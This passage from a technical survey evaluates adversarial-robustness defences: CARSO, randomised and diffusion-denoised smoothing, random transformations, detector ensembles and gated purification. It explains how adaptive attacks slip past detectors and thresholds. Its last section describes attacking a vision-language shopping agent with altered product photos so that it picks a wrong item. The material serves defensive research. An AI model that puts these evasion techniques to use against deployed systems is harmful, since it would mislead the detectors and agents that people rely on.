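CARSO is the least general of the designs that leave the classifier's weights unchanged. Its training uses adversarial examples at a chosen budget, and its purifier takes a particular network's activations as input, so it can't simply be moved to a different classifier. Like COUP and ZeroPur, it needs access to the classifier's internals. It also runs the classifier nine times for every image.

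In return, Ballarin and colleagues report large gains. The budget is 8/255 throughout, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Clean, classifier alone | Clean, CARSO | Robust, classifier alone | Robust, CARSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 67.7% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 68.1% | 39.2% | 66.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.2% | 56.3% | 31.3% | 53.6% |

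If these results hold, adding a purifier can make a robust classifier much more robust, which the combination that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018 did not do. On CIFAR-100, CARSO scores 24 points higher than the best adversarially trained classifier that Ballarin and colleagues list.

CARSO was attacked end-to-end with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, using 100 steps and 20 draws per gradient. The classifier alone was attacked with standard AutoAttack. CARSO uses a variational autoencoder partly because gradients pass through it exactly, so the attack needs no BPDA. On CIFAR-10, CARSO was also tested with the PGD with EOT procedure that Lee and Kim designed for diffusion purifiers, and its accuracy under that attack was 76.9%.

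### Whether CARSO's gain is real

The CIFAR-100 result is suspicious. The attack lowers CARSO's accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 68.1% to 66.7%, but lowers the classifier's by 35 points. On CIFAR-10, the same attack lowers CARSO's accuracy by 11 points. An attacker's task is usually easier with 100 classes than with ten, as it was for the classifier alone.

A comparison in Ballarin and colleagues' appendix raises a more serious doubt. CARSO combines the scores with the formula

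Pᵢ = (1/Z) · ∏ₐ exp(exp(lᵢₐ)),

where lᵢₐ is the score of class i on reconstruction a, and Z makes the results add up to 1. They tried three other rules with the same purifier and classifier, and attacked each version separately.

| How the scores are combined | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 86.9% | 0.9% | 68.1% | 4.4% |
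| Average the probabilities | 86.9% | 0.9% | 68.1% | 4.4% |
| CARSO's formula | 86.9% | 76.1% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 86.9% | 86.0% | 68.1% | 67.0% |

With either kind of averaging, the system is far easier to attack than the classifier alone, which kept 67.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Gu and Rigazio found the same problem with a much simpler purifier. CARSO's entire gain therefore depends on the formula.

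Ballarin and colleagues credit the formula with stopping an attacker from changing the outcome by targeting a few reconstructions. Lowering one score can't reduce its factor in the product below 1, and they argue that dividing by Z limits the effect of raising one. But Z is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class wins. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so CARSO simply picks the class with the largest value of

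Σₐ exp(lᵢₐ).

This sum can give a single reconstruction a lot of influence. Suppose seven reconstructions give the correct class a score of 5 and the eighth gives a wrong class a score of 8, with all other scores near zero. The correct class totals about 7e⁵ ≈ 1,039 and the wrong one about e⁸ ≈ 2,981, so the wrong class wins. Either kind of averaging, or a majority vote, would choose the correct class.

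CARSO's formula could instead be making the system harder to attack with gradient-based methods. If the correct class scores 5 on all eight reconstructions and its nearest rival scores 2, averaging the probabilities gives the correct class about 95%, which leaves a gradient the attack can use. Under CARSO's formula, the rival's probability is about e⁻¹¹²⁸ times that of the correct class. A computer rounds this to zero, so the standard loss has no gradient.

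Ballarin and colleagues checked for masked gradients. AutoAttack's built-in diagnostics raised no warning, so missing gradients are unlikely to be the whole explanation, although gradients can exist and still be a poor guide. The researchers also repeated the attack with a budget of 0.95, almost the full range of colour values, and accuracy fell below 4.7% on CIFAR-10, below 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and to about zero on TinyImageNet. This shows that the attack can work with that budget, but not that it works well at 8/255. An attack with almost no limit should succeed every time, so any accuracy above zero on CIFAR-10 would mean that it missed adversarial examples that should have been easy to find.

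Ballarin and colleagues call the majority-vote results untrustworthy because more than 99% of the gradients were zero or undefined. But on CIFAR-100, the 67.0% they reject is almost the same as the 66.7% they accept for their own formula.

An evaluator could settle much of this by taking the images that defeat the averaging version and giving them to the version with CARSO's formula. If an attack makes the classifier choose the same wrong label on all eight reconstructions, all four rules return that label. The formula could only correct images whose reconstructions receive different labels, and it would have to correct about three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test set to justify the reported accuracy. The comparison of the four rules doesn't include this test, and the attack on CARSO doesn't include Square Attack, which was run on the classifier by itself. Until someone runs such tests, a weak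 attack explains the gain better than successful purification does.

Searches found no independent re-evaluation of CARSO, although Ballarin and colleagues have published their code and trained models. Outside evaluators have tested SOAP, a purifier by Shi and colleagues. SOAP's classifier also trains on a second, label-free task, which later guides purification. Shi and colleagues reported 51.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, using FGSM examples computed against the classifier without purification. In their evaluation, FGSM often lowered accuracy more than PGD did, a sign of obfuscated gradients. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* reports an attack that pushed every intermediate image, as well as the final one, towards a wrong label. This attack reduced SOAP's accuracy to 3.7% after 1,000 steps.

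## Randomised front ends and provable guarantees

A better attack could defeat any of these purifiers, as one defeated SOAP. Randomised smoothing instead provides a provable guarantee. It makes many copies of an image, adds heavy random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. For many images, it also gives a radius within which no attack can change that label. The proof holds for any classifier, including one with a purifier in front of it.

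### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier h:

h(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. When colour values range from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 corresponds to about 64 levels.

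Suppose f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Then h returns A for every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.25, R is about 0.32. To exceed this radius, an attacker would have to change a single colour value by more than 82 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5 levels each. Raising p to 0.99 increases R to 0.58.

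The proof treats the noisy copies of x as a cloud centred on x. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud, but if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that f must give similar answers on both. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The probability of class A then falls from p to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone, although a particular network may be robust well beyond it.

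For a neural network, p cannot be computed exactly, so the procedure estimates it. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class, then another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the bound is no higher than one half, the procedure abstains. The number of copies also limits the radius R. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the lower bound on p is only about 0.99993, and R can't exceed about 3.8σ.

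### Putting a denoiser between the noise and the classifier

The theorem holds for an ordinary classifier, but the certificates are usually useless. Ordinary training includes hardly any images with this much noise, so the classifier labels them badly and p is low. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy images, so the defence no longer leaves the classifier unchanged.

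*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser D in front of the classifier f. The system adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes it with D, and passes the result to f. D only has to remove the added noise, not the attacker's perturbation. Because the defender knows the noise distribution exactly, training D requires no adversarial examples and no guess about the attack.

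They trained some denoisers to reproduce the clean image and others with a *stability objective*, which rewards the denoiser when the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The stability objective requires gradients from the classifier, so they used other networks as stand-ins for classifiers they treated as inaccessible.

The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The classifiers are a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

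| System | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 7% | 3% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained with stand-ins | 45% | 20% | 31% |
| Denoiser trained with the classifier itself | 56% | 41% | 33% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 59% | 45% | 52% |

Adding the denoiser raised the number of certificates from almost none to a useful number, without any change to the classifier. The stand-in classifiers worked nearly as well as the real one on ImageNet but much less well on CIFAR-10. Retraining the classifier still gave the best results, particularly on ImageNet.

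Denoisers trained with the stability objective generally gave higher certified accuracy than those trained only to reproduce the original image, but their output looked worse. For example, they left strange artefacts in a picture of an elephant.

Salman and colleagues also tested their method on four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without any knowledge of the underlying models. On 100 ImageNet photographs, smoothing gave more certificates with their denoisers than without. A company that rents its classifier can therefore get provable guarantees from a filter, but it has to query the service many times for each image. Salman and colleagues used only 100 noisy copies of each image because of the cost. At 99.9% confidence, 100 copies can't certify a radius above 0.38 with σ = 0.25, even if they all receive the same label.

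### Using a ready-made diffusion model

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this by using published diffusion models, which can already remove noise of many strengths. A diffusion model expects an image scaled by √α with noise of variance 1 − α, so they find the time step at which

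σ² = (1 − α) / α,

scale the noisy image to match, and run the model once. (In this formula, σ is on the model's own scale from −1 to 1, where it is twice as large.)

DiffPure removes its noise in many small steps, whereas Carlini and colleagues use the diffusion model's first estimate of the clean image. Using a single step makes thousands of repetitions practical, and it also made the classifiers more accurate. The usual procedure adds fresh noise at every step, which destroys information about the original image that the model then fills in with new details. The resulting images looked more realistic than those denoised in one step, which were blurry but mostly faithful, but they sometimes showed a different object. The extra noise seems to be the main problem, because a sampler that takes many steps without adding noise did better than a single step. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this sampler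 raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph and BEiT, a large classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy. The clean column gives accuracy with smoothing, and the other columns give certified accuracy at each radius.

| Noise σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
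|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because the number of copies limits R. With 10,000 copies, R can't exceed about 3.2σ, or 0.8 when σ is 0.25. Papers usually report results for the best noise level at each radius, but a real system has to choose one level. A defender who wants some protection at a radius of 2.0 has to accept 60% clean accuracy.

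The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier result from any method and more than twice the 33% of Salman and colleagues. (Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but their table lists an earlier method that is one or two points ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, and ten points ahead at 3.0.) Some of the gain must come from BEiT, a far better classifier than a ResNet-50. But on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet trained without extra data reached 55.7% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 41% for Salman and colleagues.

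Training on a range of noise levels explains part of the improvement. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and measured a classifier's accuracy on images denoised from σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% when the diffusion model had trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with three levels, and 72.3% with the full range.

### What fine-tuning the classifier adds

Because denoised images still differ from the photographs the classifier trained on, Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned two classifiers on denoised CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet-28-10 and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a much larger dataset. Clean accuracy is for σ = 0.25, and each certified accuracy is for the best noise level at that radius.

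| Classifier | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| WideResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the WideResNet's certified accuracy by six to ten points and the ViT's by two or three, and it also raised clean accuracy. This is good evidence that changing the classifier can improve a system that already has a purifier, because no stronger attack can remove these gains. However, fine-tuning only taught the classifier to recognise denoised images, whereas adversarial training would have added a separate defence.

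Later work has kept this design and tried to improve its parts. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised and ordinary images, and warns that errors build up when a model denoises in many steps. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same ImageNet diffusion model as Carlini and colleagues, with a BEiT classifier, and takes their method as its baseline. It found that classifying five denoised versions of each noisy copy and taking a vote raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting makes the most likely label even more likely, which enlarges the certified radius for images the system usually classifies correctly but makes errors more likely on images it usually gets wrong.

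### Why the guarantee covers the whole system

Cohen and colleagues allow f to be "any deterministic or random function", so it can be a denoiser followed by a classifier, or a much longer chain, and the certificate applies to the whole chain. Even an attacker who knows every weight can't change the answer within the radius. The chain may include an adversarially trained classifier, and each part affects the certificate only by changing p.

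The noise has to come before any other preprocessing, though. If 4-bit colour reduction is placed in front of a smoothed classifier, the certificate applies to a radius around the rounded image and doesn't limit how much the rounding can enlarge a perturbation. If the rounding comes after the noise, it becomes part of f and the theorem covers it.

DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise first, but it normally purifies and classifies an image only once, while the theorem is about the label that would win a vote over all possible noise. If the correct label has p = 0.9, a single pass misclassifies even an unattacked image one time in ten. *Stochastic Security* (2020) makes a related distinction for purifiers based on energy models, between the average output over all random choices, which defines a fixed classifier, and a single pass, which is only a noisy sample of that average. It argues that a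 fair evaluation should use the average.

One could certify DiffPure by running it many times on an image and counting the labels. At its usual CIFAR-10 setting, t* = 0.1, the noise is equivalent to σ = 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Du and colleagues combined 50 passes. If all 50 gave the label chosen from an earlier batch, the theorem would certify an L2 radius of about 0.19. A full test with 100,000 passes could certify a radius of up to 0.65, but it would take almost 11 hours per image at the 2.6 images a second that *AMRM-Pure* reports for DiffPure.

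### What the certificates leave out

The certified radius is measured in the L2 norm, while most evaluations of purifiers use L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity attack of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, and the certified accuracies above already fall to about 36% at a radius of 1.0. An L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against L-infinity changes of only 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.33/255 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. Salman and colleagues point out that smoothing can certify other norms with other kinds of noise, such as uniform noise for L1, if the defender trains the denoiser on that noise.

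DiffPure's noise has the same limitation. At t* = 0.1, an L-infinity attack of 8/255 can have an L2 norm about ten times σ. A certificate would need Φ⁻¹(p) to be above ten, but 100,000 noisy copies can show only that it is above 3.8. This theorem therefore does not support the 42% accuracy that DiffPure keeps under such attacks.

Certified defences are surprisingly competitive against small L2 attacks. With an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues measured 77.6% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 and 50 passes. The fine-tuned WideResNet of Carlini and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 63.8% at that radius. A better attack could reduce DiffPure's figure, whereas the certified figure is a lower bound on the system's robustness. The trade-off is lower clean accuracy, at 85.9% for the certified system compared with 93.3% for DiffPure.

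Certification is also slow. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images a second on an A100 graphics card, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Processing 10,000 copies would take about four hours if that figure is for each image, or about eight minutes if it is for the whole batch.

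A system that needs only a prediction, without a certified radius, can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction. But the system abstains when the vote is too close to be reliable. It abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just short of the certified radius, which can't change the winning label but can make the vote so close that the system usually abstains. That could be a serious problem for a system that has to act on every image, such as one in a car.

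### Random transformations without a certificate

Many defences use randomness without provable guarantees. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* broke random cropping and random resizing by averaging gradients over many draws (EOT). Other researchers responded by adding more randomness. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT, 2019) applies several image transformations from a collection of 25, in random order and with random settings. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), BaRT's designers claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training, but they had tested it with attacks that used approximate gradients.

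Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, first tested whether the older defences were random enough to require EOT. They repeated earlier attacks with a single random draw per step, sometimes with smaller steps. Against random cropping, the attack succeeded on 99.0% of images with 1,000 gradient computations, while the original attack had succeeded on 100% with 30,000. Against random resizing, it succeeded on 100% of images with only 200 computations. An attack of many small steps already averages over the randomness. EOT became useful only when the defence was more random, for example when it added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.

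Their main argument concerns defences that *are* random enough. Strong random transformations make images hard to classify, so designers usually train the classifier on transformed images to restore its accuracy. The classifier thereby learns to give the same answer whatever the transformation does. If t is the random transformation and training succeeds perfectly, then

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every image and every random choice. But then the transformation has no effect on the output, and an attack that works on f alone works on the whole system.

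Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple problem. Each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the input's sign, and the attacker can shift the input by 1 in either direction. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

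They measure robustness as the share of *correctly classified* inputs that are still right after the attack, which is shown in the last column of the table. The column before it, which follows from the same formulas, gives the usual measure, the share of all inputs that are right after the attack.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Right under attack, of all inputs | Right under attack, of those right before |
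|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Classifier adapted to the shift | 76.0% | 50.0% | 65.8% |
| Adapted, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 50.0% | 59.4% |

(The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives 67.7% in one place for the 70.4%, but the formula gives 70.4%.)

By Gao and colleagues' measure, the random shift makes the classifier more robust, and adapting the classifier removes the benefit. The shift brings no benefit by the usual measure, which is the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack. The apparent gain arises because the shift makes the classifier wrong about more inputs before the attack, leaving fewer correct answers for the attacker to change. When the attacker can change inputs by at most 0.5, the defence lowers the share of all inputs that stay right from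 69.1% to 60.9%, and adapting the classifier raises it only to 63.8%. This supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the apparent robustness of such defences comes from the errors they introduce.

The example uses a linear classifier, so it doesn't show what happens with neural networks. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier with Gaussian noise returns the same classifier, so a majority vote could not have helped in this example. A neural network's decision boundary is much more irregular, and voting over noisy copies of an image can move the boundary away from images it would otherwise pass close to.

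Gao and colleagues therefore also tested a real network, a ResNet-34 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They took a majority vote over 500 random draws and used end-to-end attacks of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. With up to six of BaRT's transformations, fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ 0.3 or more, attackers could almost never force a label of their choice on the original classifier, but they succeeded much more often after it was fine-tuned on noisy images.

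This need not contradict the certified results, in which training on noisy or denoised images makes the system *more* robust, because the two experiments measure different things. A classifier without this training gives poor answers on noisy images, so it earns few certificates, but it is also hard to steer towards a particular wrong label. The attacks are also much larger than any certified radius. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, an L-infinity attack of 8/255 can have an L2 length of about 12. In a shorter account of their work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues name randomised smoothing as the only exception they know of when the attacker has full knowledge.

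### What this implies for combinations

A defender who puts a random purifier in front of a classifier will probably want to fine-tune the classifier on purified images. If the purifier's protection depends on confusing the classifier, fine-tuning could remove that protection, and robust accuracy measured beforehand would no longer be valid. The defender would have to repeat the end-to-end attack on the purifier and fine-tuned classifier or, with smoothing, compute new certificates.

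The same reasoning applies to a classifier that already tolerates random changes. Song and colleagues' strongest adversarially trained classifier, for example, lost hardly any accuracy under random noise. Adding that kind of noise in front of it would change few of its answers, so there is little reason to expect the noise to protect it much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes from practice that defences rarely benefit from randomness that has no principled role in their design.

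It is less clear how far this applies to diffusion purifiers. Gao and colleagues count DiffPure among the defences their analysis covers, but say that understanding its robustness would take substantial further work. DiffPure keeps high clean accuracy with classifiers that never trained on its output, so it doesn't need the fine-tuning that weakened BaRT. Unlike simple noise, it also changes images in ways that depend on their content. But much of its protection does seem to come from randomness.

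Randomness can be more useful against an attacker who sees only the system's answers and can make few queries. The answers vary between queries, so the attacker has trouble telling whether a small change to the input helped. But Gao and colleagues warn that such an attacker may be able to work out which transformations the system uses and average over them on a local copy.

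## Combining several filters, detectors and selective purification

A defender who cannot change the classifier can still use more than one defence around it, hoping that each will catch attacks the others miss. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on three combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, always against an attacker who knew the whole defence.

### Three combinations under attack

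Their attack searches for the smallest L2 change that produces a wrong answer. It has no distortion limit, so it should nearly always succeed. The more useful result is therefore how much distortion each defence forces the attacker to add. For each dataset, they started with 100 test images and dropped those the classifier already got wrong.

The first combination was the feature-squeezing detector with both squeezers, which compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a colour-reduced version and a median-filtered one. Rounding colours leaves no gradient to follow, so He and colleagues ran the search without the rounding, then rounded each intermediate image to see whether it still fooled the classifier. For the full detector, they followed the gradients of the original and smoothed versions together, and kept only images on which all three outputs agreed closely enough to pass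 the detector.

The attacks on the squeezers and the combined detector succeeded on every image. The table gives the average L2 distortion.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination required 23% more distortion than colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it required less, 0.601 compared with 0.945. But an image that passes the combined detector gets similar scores with and without colour reduction, so it will usually fool colour reduction alone too. The search against colour reduction must therefore have missed closer examples, and 0.945 overstates the distortion needed. The 0.601 is still above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, so this attack would have failed on some images at that budget.

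He and colleagues also attacked a committee of classifiers proposed by Abbasi and Gagné, which replaces the classifier instead of adding a front end but relies on the same hope. On MNIST, one member recognises all ten digits and 20 specialists each recognise a subset, chosen according to which digits attacks tend to confuse. He and colleagues summed the losses of every member that could recognise a chosen wrong digit, and got all of those members to agree on it for every image. The average distortion was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier. Some of that increase probably comes from targeting a chosen digit, which is harder, since the single-classifier figure appears to be the 1.38 above, from attacks that could produce any wrong digit.

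The last combination joined three detectors that different teams had designed separately. One is a network that learns to tell clean images from attacked ones, one does the same from the classifier's internal layers, and one measures how unusual the activations in the final hidden layer are. The system rejects an image if any detector objects. To attack all of them at once, He and colleagues treated rejection as an extra class:

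G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ F(x)ⱼ, where D(x) = maxₖ Dₖ(x).

F gives the classifier's scores for its n classes, and Dₖ is positive when detector k flags the input. If any detector flags the input, the extra class gets the highest score. An ordinary attack that makes the combined model G output a wrong class among the original n has therefore fooled the classifier and all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, fooling all four raised the necessary distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, still far below the usual budget.

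The detectors shared some weaknesses. Perturbations made only to evade the internal-layer detector also evaded the image-based one 51% of the time and the activation-based one 92% of the time. But perturbations made to evade the activation-based detector evaded the other two only about 20% of the time.

### Larger collections and longer chains

*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic about weak defences. It found that each image transformation works against some attacks and not others, and that two or three are rarely enough to cover them all. It therefore uses many transformations, trains a separate classifier on the images each one produces, and combines the classifiers' outputs by vote. This variety should help against an attacker who doesn't know about the vote, but one who does can add up the classifiers' losses and choose a perturbation against the total, as He and colleagues did with the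 committee.

The BaRT defence applies a variety of random transformations in a single chain, in random order. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* rebuilt it for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and attacked it at 16/255. Clean accuracy was 88.1%. Robust accuracy was 52.3% when the attack used small trained networks as substitutes for most of the transformations, as BaRT's designers had done, but 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed. The substitutes could move information only about ten pixels, so they couldn't imitate a crop that shifts the image much further. One bad substitute can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

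The same researchers then tuned a chain of differentiable transformations to be as robust as possible. Its accuracy was 70.8% under a standard EOT attack but 6.3% under their improved one. They also tried adding adversarial training, which was promising on CIFAR-10 but still did worse than ordinary adversarial training alone.

Chaining two diffusion purifiers doesn't clearly help either. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tested this on a system that checks whether a voice belongs to a claimed speaker. It reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal (lower is better). Under a 50-step attack that took the defence into account, the rate was 10.4% with AudioPure, 11.2% with the paper's own PnP-Diff, and 12.0% with PnP-Diff followed by AudioPure. A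 longer chain usually makes gradients harder to compute, which should have weakened the attack and made the pair look more robust than it was.

### Purifying only when it seems necessary

Every added filter can also damage clean inputs. Selective purification is meant to avoid this by estimating whether, where or how strongly an input needs purifying. Adaptive PixelDefend, an early example, used a probability threshold to exempt images that already looked normal.

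*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* describes SSNI, which chooses DiffPure's noise level for each image. It uses the diffusion model's score, which tends to be longer for attacked images and to grow with the perturbation. SSNI averages the score over several noise levels, takes the length m of the result, and sets the number of noising steps to

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(m − μ)/τ)).

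Here t* is DiffPure's usual 100 steps, μ is the average m for clean images, and τ controls how sharply the noise increases with m. The constant b lets the most suspicious images receive more than t* steps. Without b, an average clean image gets 50 steps. With τ = 20, the value used on CIFAR-10, an image whose m is 20 above μ gets 73.

With a WideResNet-28-10, SSNI raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.7% to 93.3%, but robust accuracy under PGD with EOT at 8/255 rose only from 48.0% to 48.6%, no more than the variation between runs. SSNI improved the robust accuracy of a guided diffusion purifier more, by four points.

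The estimate also gives an attacker something new to aim at. Suppose a system purifies an image only if some measure of suspicion d exceeds a threshold η. An attacker then succeeds with any x′ within the budget for which either of these is true:

- d(x′) ≤ η, and f(x′) is wrong.
- d(x′) > η, and f(g(x′)) is wrong.

If the system purified every input, the attacker would always have to get past g. With the threshold, the attacker can avoid g, but only by keeping d below the threshold.

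Harmless processing can also look suspicious. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tried to recognise attacks on deepfake image detectors by how much the detector's response changed after a median filter. For one detector, an attacked image looked more suspicious than a clean fake with probability 0.997. For the two-detector system, the probability was 0.530, barely better than guessing, when attacked images were compared with genuine photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 80. A purifier that relied on this signal would treat ordinary compressed photographs as attacks.

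### A gate for audio deepfake detectors

Selective purification suits deepfake detection because the traces that reveal synthetic speech are subtle and a purifier can easily remove them. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes a purifier designed for this setting, in which an attacker slightly alters a synthetic clip so that a detector accepts it as genuine.

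Their system works in three stages:

1. Purify the clip lightly and measure how far the detector's "genuine" score falls.
2. Compare the fall with a threshold, η = μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for unattacked clips.
3. If the fall exceeds η, purify the original clip strongly and classify the result. Otherwise, classify the clip unchanged.

The purifier is an image diffusion model fine-tuned on spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. Kayhan and Yan trained it on both genuine and synthetic speech so that it wouldn't make synthetic clips sound more genuine. They chose one group of settings for each detector using examples of three attacks, then tested those settings on new clips with the same three attacks. They call the settings attack-agnostic, meaning only that the settings don't change from one attack to another.

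The table compares the gate with uniform purification, which purifies every clip at the same strength. Each cell gives the equal error rate without an attack, then the average under the three attacks, for 600 synthetic and 600 genuine clips. The attacks were designed without taking the defence into account.

| Detector | No defence | Uniform purification | Gated purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.2% / 52.6% | 4.1% / 8.4% | 1.8% / 3.8% |
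| RawGAT-ST | 1.3% / 22.7% | 3.2% / 8.1% | 1.7% / 3.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.2% / 48.7% | 4.5% / 25.2% | 2.8% / 18.8% |

The gate improved both figures for every detector. Although it can only reduce the number of clips that get purified, it helps under attack because the error rate there also counts mistakes on genuine clips, which were not attacked. Strong purification damages these clips, and the gate leaves most of them unpurified.

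Kayhan and Yan then attacked the whole system using BPDA with EOT (20 steps, eight random draws per step) on 120 synthetic and 120 genuine clips. The gate had flagged over 90% of attacked clips when the attacker didn't know about it. It now flagged only 33% for AASIST and 34% for RawGAT-ST, because the attack kept the fall in score just below the threshold.

Under this attack, AASIST had an error rate of 25.0% with the gate and 26.7% with uniform purification, while RawGAT-ST had 13.3% and 14.2%. With 120 clips of each kind, those gaps are about two clips and one clip. Rounding the audio to fewer levels did better than either on AASIST, at 16.7%. The gate still did better on unattacked clips, with error rates of 0% and 0.8% against 2.5% and 4.2% for uniform purification.

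A stronger attack would probably increase the error rates further. BPDA treated the purifier as the identity function, which Wang and colleagues found to be a poor approximation for diffusion purifiers. This approximation also gives the attacker no direct gradient for the fall in score. An attack could add a penalty whenever the fall exceeds η, much as He and colleagues built their detectors into the attack. Kayhan and Yan say their method fails mainly when an attack evades the gate, and warn that more steps or draws could weaken it further.

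### Web pages that AI agents read as images

Some AI agents work from a picture of a web page, so a seller could alter a product photo to influence what the agent buys. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested purifiers on such an agent, built on the openly available model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to pick a requested product from five on a page, and the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 levels. People could see the changes but still recognised the products.

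Purifiers designed for classifiers often shrink the input to the diffusion model's usual size, which makes small text unreadable. On a separate test with questions about text in photographs, shrinking the input reduced clean accuracy by 35.7 points for one purifier. The study therefore ran the purifiers on overlapping tiles at full resolution.

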